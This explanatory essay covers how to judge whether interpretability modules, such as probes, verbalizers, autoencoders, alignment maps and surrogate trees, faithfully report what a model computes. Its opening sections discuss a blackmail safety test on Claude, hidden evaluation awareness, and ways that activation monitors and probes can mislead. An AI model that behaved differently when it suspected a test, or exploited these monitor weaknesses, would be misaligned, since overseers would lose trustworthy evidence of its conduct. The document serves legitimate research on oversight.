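# Measuring the trustworthiness of models used to explain other models

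## What an interpretation module is and what trusting it requires

Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside a trained AI model. Much of it now relies on a second model. Researchers train this model, feed it data from inside the first, and treat its output as information about the first. It may be a classifier with a few thousand adjustable numbers, a decision tree, or a language model as large as the one under study. We call the second model an interpretation module, or module for short, and the first the studied model. Because the module is also trained, it can be wrong, and its output may show no sign of the error.

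Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has a safety test of whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a suspicion that the scene was staged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a module that turns Claude's internal numbers into English. Part of the output read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the module is right that Claude suspected a test, Claude's restraint is weak evidence of how it would act outside one.

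We can no longer settle such questions by reading a model's own reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models brought the subject up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

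A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer and position in the text is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. A held-out test then measures its errors on examples not used in training. A good held-out score rules out plain memorisation but doesn't show which rule the module learned. Words such as "suspects" are shorthand for information in the activations that marks a situation as a test.

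### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. The report about Kyle is highly plausible, because the scene is melodramatic and most readers of the transcript would suspect a test. But the report would be just as plausible if Claude had taken the scene at face value.

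Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions with the system, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier works. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful to the model. Human approval doesn't prove faithfulness either, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation.

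A strange explanation may come from a faulty explainer or from a flawed model, and an observer cannot confidently tell which, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. Instead of measuring faithfulness directly, researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of the kind of module that Anthropic used on Claude, calls the module's explanations "plausible" rather than "true" because no ground truth exists for the underlying computation.

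Jacovi and Goldberg would also ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation approximates the model's computation and so loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

### Three kinds of claim

The difficulty of checking a module's output depends on what the output is about. "The text mentions an engineer named Kyle" is a claim about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. "The model represents this scene as a test" is a claim about what the activation contains. "The model refrained from blackmail because it took the scene for a test" is a claim about causes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a similar distinction between truths determined by the input, by the activation, and by the whole forward pass, which is the full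 computation that produced the activation. The third category includes what a model plans or intends, and is of most interest for monitoring.

Denamganaï also gives a condition for when reading a model's activations can help. Whether a monitor reads a transcript, an activation or both, it can settle a claim only if the claim holds for every forward pass that would have produced what it read. A monitor with both can therefore beat a monitor with the transcript alone only on claims that the transcript does not settle. A module that sees only the activation may even do worse on claims about the text, because an activation need not keep every detail of it. So a test made up of questions about the input cannot show that reading activations adds anything to reading the transcript, however well a module does on it.

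Claims about what a model represents can't be checked against a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that ought to make Claude more or less suspicious that it was being tested, and checked whether the module's readings followed. They compared tests with real user traffic, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model by adding to its activations a vector associated with being under test. The readings moved in the expected direction, though several of the differences for the rewritten prompts were within noise. The first two methods change the text, so a module that merely picked up test-like wording would also pass those checks. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is better evidence that the readings depend on the activation.

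A representation might be present in a model without affecting its behaviour, so showing that it has an effect requires changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude ended the second with "rabbit", and the module's text at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

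### Four ways a module can mislead

A module may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activation. The classic case is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations, such as a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from an activation that preserves everything in the input. High accuracy may then reflect only what the probe has learned. In the blackmail test, Claude's activation might represent the engineer, the affair and the planned retirement without any conclusion about them, and a capable module might draw the conclusion on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such inference the most worrying possibility for their method. They speculate that a module with a single activation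 has less scope for it than Claude would have in answering a follow-up question, because Claude could reread the whole transcript and combine cues it had not combined before.

The module may also have learned the answer beforehand, in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examines verbalizers, language models that turn an activation into text. If a verbalizer is given an activation from a model that is reading about Alice and is asked which country she comes from, its answer may come from the activation or from facts it learned in training. When the verbalizer is a copy of the studied model, both models have learned the same facts, so a correct answer doesn't reveal its source. Similarly, a verbalizer whose training data included accounts of AI blackmail tests might call the Kyle scene a test regardless of how Claude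 interpreted it.

A verbalizer can also seem informative by restating the model's input. Li and colleagues use the term "privileged information" for facts that can be learned from a model's internals but not from ordinary prompting. A verbalizer that recovers the prompt from the activation and reasons from that prompt provides no privileged information, even when its answers are accurate.

Far smaller modules have a version of this problem. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to tell benchmark questions from everyday user requests. The probe, which computes one weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the requests. Devbunova then used another language model to rewrite the requests in benchmark layouts, such as multiple-choice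 questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation too, because it had learned to detect the layout. Training on data in which layout and purpose varied separately reduced the error to 7.2%, although the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts.

Layout may also be what makes the studied model aware that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid formatting among the cues behind evaluation awareness, along with memorised benchmarks and reasoning about the intent of a prompt, and reports that larger models rely relatively more on context. A probe that relies on layout would presumably be more misleading for those models.

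Training may also reward something other than truth. The module that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used is a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from those words alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. Its developers state that nothing in this objective requires the words to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï adds that the objective doesn't require a description to rule out a false alternative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that under this training the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the studied model will do, but unsupported details also increase. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a generator trained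 on explanations written by people, which learns to produce plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful.

### Simpler in which sense

A common rule of thumb is that a module should be simpler than the model it explains. One argument for this is that if a module can do very little by itself, whatever it finds must have come from the studied model. The other is that a module as opaque as the studied model would need its own explainer, and so on. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses the term "second-order trust problems" for cases where the trustworthiness of an explanation is itself unclear.

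"Simpler" has at least five meanings in this debate, and a module can be simple in one and elaborate in another.

| Sense of "simpler" | Linear probe | Verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | One weight per number in the activation, plus a constant | About as many as the studied model |
| Restricted class of functions | Weighted sums only | Anything a language model of that size can compute |
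| Less knowledge | Only what its labelled examples taught it | What the studied model knows, since it starts as a copy |
| Narrower output channel | One score | Up to about 500 tokens of text |
| Legibility to a person | Open workings, bare number as output | Opaque workings, English as output |

The attribution argument requires the module to have a restricted class of functions, so that it cannot compute the answer itself, and limited knowledge, so that it cannot supply the answer from memory. Li and colleagues call a verbalizer too expressive when it has knowledge the studied model lacks, because it then fabricates answers from that knowledge. Parameter count is at best a rough proxy for either property. The regress argument requires the module's workings to be legible. Legible output does not meet that requirement, and mostly makes a module more plausible. A narrow output channel leaves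 less room for invented detail but also less room for discovery. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. A probe for evaluation awareness could not have detected this.

Simplicity does not guarantee that a module is trustworthy in any of these senses. Devbunova's probe was small and linear and had no background knowledge, but its results were still misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone still has to verify. Shen argues that trust does not require looking inside a module at all. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people can come to trust a black box by running it often enough on the relevant task. This argument has some force, but it works best where someone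 can check the outputs. A cardiologist can compare the machine's reading with other signs from the patient's heart, but nobody can compare a module's reading of Claude's suspicions with the suspicions themselves.

### What a metric has to do

A module's score means little without a comparison score from a case where the module should fail. Hewitt and Liang give probes a control task with arbitrary labels, which only the probe itself can have learned. The gap between real and control accuracy, called selectivity, guards against what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as accuracy that reflects the capacity of the classifier. As a no-activation baseline, Li and colleagues ask the verbalizer's questions of a model that sees only the text. Denamganaï compares a description with a rival that differs in a single claim. Devbunova uses rewritten requests to test whether probes rely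 on layout. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this fault, since probes can reach nearly 100% on it using layout alone.

The comparison also needs correct labels, and the obvious ways of labelling whether a model suspects a test fail. The source of a prompt shows whether it came from a test but not whether the model noticed, and asking the model afterwards changes the input. To build in a label, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that print the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the written reasoning and kept the sign. With no added system prompt, the sign appeared on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, and on none from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. HarmBench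 is also a test, so scoring modules by the source of the prompts would penalize them for agreeing with the sign on HarmBench. When a system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the sign appeared on 94.3% of HarmBench requests.

Donnelly and colleagues used these labels to test ten linear probes, 22 readouts of the Jacobian Lens (which translates an activation into scores for individual words), and activation oracles (verbalizers that answer free-form questions). They built all of them on the original model, so none had any information about what the sign meant. Neither the simple nor the complex modules reliably recovered that meaning, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues. The labels may be incomplete, however. On HarmBench, the original Qwen model voiced a suspicion of evaluation in 14.0% of its reasoning traces, while the retrained version never printed the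 sign. Either retraining weakened the model's recognition of evaluations or the sign misses some of that recognition. If the sign misses some, a module could be right about the model and still be scored as wrong.

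## Small probes and the control task

The ten linear probes in Donnelly and colleagues' test are the smallest kind of interpretation module. Researchers have argued for years about what a probe's score means. Much of the argument dates from 2019 and 2020 and concerns grammar, where people can supply the right answers. Language models were much smaller then, but the problems it raised don't depend on model size.

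To train a probe, a researcher picks a property that people have labelled in a body of text, such as each word's part of speech. The researcher runs the text through the studied model, keeping the model's parameters fixed, and stores the activation for each word. The probe learns to predict the label from the activation alone, and the researcher measures its accuracy on text it was not trained on. Hewitt and Liang did this with ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe, which computes one weighted sum per tag, reached 97.2% accuracy, and a multilayer probe, which first passes the activation through a hidden layer of 1,000 units, reached 97.3%.

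These scores do not show that ELMo works out parts of speech. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and recalling its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that kept ELMo's context-free word vectors but had random, untrained parameters in the layers above them. A linear probe on those layers still reached 96.3% accuracy. High accuracy shows that a probe can predict the tag from the activation, but the studied model may not have computed the tag, or may have computed it without using it.

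### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can do by memorising. For each distinct word (a word type), they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the real tags occur. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, so "run" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label, so the best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

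Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points for the linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points for the multilayer probe. The hidden layer raises the score by 0.1 points on real grammar and 21.6 points on arbitrary labels, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising, or was at least available for it. The linear probe also memorised, learning the arbitrary label for 71.2% of words.

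Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective by constraining them.

| Part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
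| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not improve selectivity here. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, while accuracy on the control task, which measures memorising, fell by 12 points.

Selectivity can also change conclusions about the studied model. Several earlier studies had found part-of-speech probes more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes rely on it. The second layer's accuracy is only slightly higher than the untrained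 network's (96.6% against 96.3%), but its selectivity is much higher (31.4 against 20.6). So a probe on the second layer must get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity.

The case for simple probes is weaker on a harder task, predicting the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on real grammar and 82.4 on the control, a difference of 6.6. (The paper's prose gives 16.7, which belongs to a version with dropout.) A multilayer probe scored 92.3 on real grammar and 93.0 on the control, a difference of −0.7. Although it did better on the control, it was also 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on real grammar. Hewitt and Liang conclude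 that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax, and that a multilayer probe is sometimes the right choice.

Researchers still use control tasks, but each one tests only for the shortcut its designer had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. A control that gives each word a fixed random label would miss this shortcut. The paper therefore uses one control that gives each position a fixed random label, and a stricter one that shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5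 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the stricter control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a deeper problem with selectivity when it tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap is its selectivity, and by this measure it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper explains that control accuracy may depend partly on the representation. The control labels are arbitrary, but they depend on the word, and the activation encodes the word. Hewitt and Liang's own layer comparison supports this. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first layer and, by subtraction, 65.2% at the second,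 so selectivity describes the probe and the representation together.

### Counting bits

Final accuracy also doesn't show how much work a probe needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that work in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a text, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels in some regular way, she can use that regularity to shorten the message. Bob needs the probe to decode it, so the total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe.

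In the online version of the code, Alice never sends the probe. The two agree in advance on its design, its random starting point and its training procedure. Alice sends a first small block of labels uncompressed. Both train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

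L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

Here K is the number of possible labels, S is the number of blocks, tᵢ marks the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels assigns to the correct labels of the next block. A correct label takes one bit to encode if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and about a seventieth of a bit if the probe gave it 99%.

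Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data had 950,028 training words and 45 tags. Without learning, encoding each tag takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, and encoding all of them takes about 5.2 million bits. The first block holds 0.1% of the words and takes around 5,000 bits. The blocks then roughly double in size, so a probe that learns the task early needs fewer bits for nearly all the later tags. Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a kind that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

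| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Code length, real task (kilobits) | Code length, control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and arbitrary labels differs by 5.6 points, while the code for the arbitrary labels is more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real ones, which Voita and Titov count as an error of the accuracy measure. That seems harsh, because a vector without context identifies the word, which is enough to determine its arbitrary label but not always its real tag, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore higher for arbitrary labels, and the measure correctly reflects this, but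 it doesn't show how much effort is needed to get near that maximum.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. By Voita and Titov's standard, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs at layer 0, while code length did so for none. Changing the random seed could also change whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy, but the order of their code lengths stayed the same.

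A second version of the code includes the probe's parameters in the code length, so training prunes units that add more to the length than they save. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for arbitrary labels kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had picked the size of their probes by hand. Here training sets the size based on the data, which partly answers how simple a probe should be. The answer still depends on the family of probes and the training procedure that Alice and Bob started with.

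### The case for the most accurate probe

Selectivity and code length both favour probes that are small or quick to learn. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this is a mistake. If the point of probing is to find out how much an activation R tells us about a property T, information theory already has a measure for it, mutual information:

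I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but any probe gives an upper bound on it, because a probe's average error in bits equals H(T | R) plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's own imperfection. A weak probe therefore underestimates how much information the activation carries about the property. The most accurate probe available, whatever its size, gives the best estimate, and deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict T from R only if R carries information about T.

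Pimentel and colleagues then raise a problem for all probing. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computation on data cannot add information about anything else. A model computes its activations from a sentence, so the activations can hold no more information about a linguistic property, such as grammar, than the sentence does. The argument also assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Someone could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the two hold the same amount of information about the property. A perfect grammar probe on BERT, a widely used language model at the time, would therefore measure how much information sentences contain about their grammar rather than anything specific to BERT.

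The argument also applies beyond grammar. When a model's parameters are fixed, the prompt determines every activation, apart from any randomness in the computation. In this sense, the text of the blackmail test already contains the answer to whether Claude represents the scene as a test, although nobody could extract it without running Claude.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem. The task becomes table lookup, which an algorithm with no learned parameters solves optimally. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang found that the multilayer probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.",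 as plural, and took this as a sign that less selective probes may be less faithful. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so the linear probe would mislead its users more often.

In place of the control task they propose a control function, which strips something out of the activation. They replaced each BERT activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and calculated how much information the context had added:

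gain = H(T | word vector) − H(T | activation)

For English parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over the word vectors was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although a true gain cannot be negative under the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the error in the estimate is one probe's shortfall minus the other's, and it is small only when both probes fit about equally well.

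The negative gains show a weakness in the advice to use the best probe. In theory the size of the probe doesn't matter, because a perfect probe extracts everything, but real probes are far enough from perfect that their scores depend heavily on how hard the information is to extract.

### Ease of extraction

This is also the main reply to the objection. A letter in cipher holds as much information as the same letter in plain English, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammar easier to extract than it is in the raw sentence, and that a simple probe can reveal whether information is in a form that anything using the activation later could exploit. They complain that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously, and that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it. They recommend that future work on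 probing focus on ease of extraction instead of probe size or amount of information.

Voita and Titov's code length is one such definition, since a shorter code means that a probe finds the rule from less data or with fewer parameters. *Pareto Probing* (2020), which Pimentel also co-wrote, proposes another. It plots a family of probes by accuracy and complexity, and keeps those for which no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. These form the Pareto frontier. The score is the area enclosed by the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, which is larger when a representation allows high accuracy at low complexity. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on a single probe, but they still have to decide how to measure complexity and where to cap it, because without a cap the area can be infinite.

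A check that takes less work is to repeat an analysis with a more flexible probe and see whether the results change. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks on formal tasks such as matching brackets, did this with a probe that had one hidden layer. The flexible probe scored 0.969 where the linear probe scored 0.961, and 0.525 where the linear probe did badly, at 0.560. The restriction to linear probes therefore did not explain the low score in that study.

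Small probes are still useful despite this objection, but it changes what they can establish. The claim that an activation contains the property is almost uninformative, because the input contains it in the same sense. It is more informative to claim that a linear probe can extract the property after a few thousand examples, because that claim is about the form in which the model holds the property and could be false.

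### Decodable and used

A probe can easily extract a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much this affected its word predictions. They found no correlation between the effect of removing a property and how well ordinary probes could extract it. Similarly, if a probe scores highly at detecting a model's suspicion of being tested, that is little evidence that the suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

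The full title of *Refit the Probe* states that single-direction ablation, which deletes one direction from the space of activations, is not a test of necessity. A model may hold the same property along several directions, so if its behaviour survives the deletion of one, it may be using another. A newly trained probe could show whether the property is still there. Deletion can also remove other information and damage behaviour for that reason, making the property seem necessary when it isn't.

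### A map that fits any algorithm

Interventions can also test the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One hypothesis is that it checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. To test this, a researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which represent whether the left pair matches. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, translates the result back into an activation, and lets the network finish. The hypothesis predicts the network's new answer. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and the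 general approach is called causal abstraction.

The alignment map is itself a trained module, so the old question about probes applies to it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

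- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs give the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order of layers, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
- The network already solves the task.

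The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input and therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. There are countably many such activations and uncountably many real numbers, so the map can encode the identity of the whole activation in each coordinate. The coordinate for "the left pair matches" then determines whether the left pair matches simply because it identifies the whole input. Copying a coordinate from another run usually creates a combination that no input produces. The algorithm specifies an output for that combination, and the third assumption, together with the continuity of the network, guarantees that uncountably many activations lead to this output. The map sends the combination to one of these activations that is not already in use. The network then gives the algorithm's answer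 because the map was built using that answer to select the activation.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data. In their experiments, though, trained maps came surprisingly close. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested picks a name by checking the order in which the names appear. Flexible, non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear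 map with eight layers aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including the random start. Linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

Sutter and colleagues also built networks whose algorithm they knew. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to follow the first formula internally and another to follow the second. In the first network, linear maps scored perfectly when tested for the first formula and about 0.75 when tested for the second. In the second network, linear maps again scored higher for the right formula, with about 0.65 for the wrong one. Non-linear maps had nearly the same high scores for both formulas in both networks, so their scores did not show which formula a network followed.

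The theorem supports one version of the claim that a module must be simple. If the map can be any function, a perfect score is guaranteed and gives no information about the network. Researchers therefore have to restrict the map by assuming something about how networks store information. But the relevant restriction is on which functions the map can be, not on its size relative to the studied model. The eight-layer map had a hidden size of only 64, so it was almost certainly far smaller than the 410-million-parameter model that it aligned so well before that model had any training.

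A stricter test of generalisation is another safeguard, besides a simpler map. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also occurred in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names absent from its training data, it failed on the untrained network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. This test distinguished the two networks without limiting the map's flexibility, much as Devbunova's rewritten prompts exposed probes that relied on layout.

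The theorem doesn't determine how tight a restriction should be. Linear maps did best in these experiments, but networks appear to store some things in non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe the feature is linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity, a trade-off that was never settled in the debate over probes. Even some linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

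## Simple stand-ins for a black-box classifier

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that a researcher trains to imitate a more complicated one so that people can read the surrogate instead. Unlike probes and alignment maps, which need access to a model's activations, a surrogate needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Much of the work on surrogates concerns classifiers that approve loans, predict crime or sort documents. A surrogate is useful only if it is simpler than the model it explains, so researchers have argued most directly about the drawbacks of simplicity when studying surrogates.

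To build a surrogate for a whole classifier, a researcher runs the classifier on several thousand inputs, records its outputs and trains a decision tree to predict those outputs, whether or not they are correct. The tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the researcher limits the number of questions to keep the tree short enough to read. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which its output matches the classifier's. Unlike the labels needed to check a verbalizer, the labels for this test are easy to get, because anyone who can run the classifier can produce more.

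### A linear fit around one decision

A tree short enough to read may imitate a complicated classifier badly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore fit a separate surrogate to each decision. Their method, LIME, chooses the surrogate

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, x is the input whose classification needs explaining, and G is a family of simple models. L measures how badly a model g in G imitates f near x, and πₓ sets how much each nearby input counts. Ω penalizes the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

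To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes random words from it many times and runs the classifier on each shortened version. It then fits a weighted sum, with one weight per word, to the classifier's probabilities. The loss is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is a shortened text, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain, D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly a version's influence falls with distance. In practice the complexity penalty is a cap. It is zero for up to K words and infinite beyond that, so the user sees at most K words with their weights.

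Such a list can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so relying on these words did not lower the accuracy score.

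The linear form also limits what LIME can report. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 90% chance of being positive, "bad" alone 10%, "not" alone 40% and an empty text 50%. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of +0.35 and "bad" a weight of +0.05. A reader would conclude that "bad" hardly matters, although deleting it from the phrase cuts the score from 90% to 40%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled versions and showing the result to the user.

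### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose a bank's classifier decides 10,000 loan applications. Of the 9,500 applicants with a credit history, it approves the 5,700 whose debts are below 40% of their income and refuses the rest. The other 500 applicants are recent immigrants whose debts are all below 40% of their income, but the classifier refuses them because they have no credit history. An auditor trains a surrogate decision tree limited to one split. The best split is on whether debts are below 40% of income, and the resulting tree agrees with the classifier on 9,500 applications, a fidelity of 95%. Splitting on credit history instead would give a fidelity of only 62%.

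The better tree approves all 500 immigrants, so its fidelity on that group is zero. The classifier refused them solely because of their credit history, which the tree's only rule doesn't use. An auditor who used the tree to check whether the bank treats immigrants differently would get the wrong answer for all 500. Training worked as intended, because a tree that maximises overall agreement will misclassify a small group if that helps it fit a large one. Measuring fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem, provided the auditor thought of the right group.

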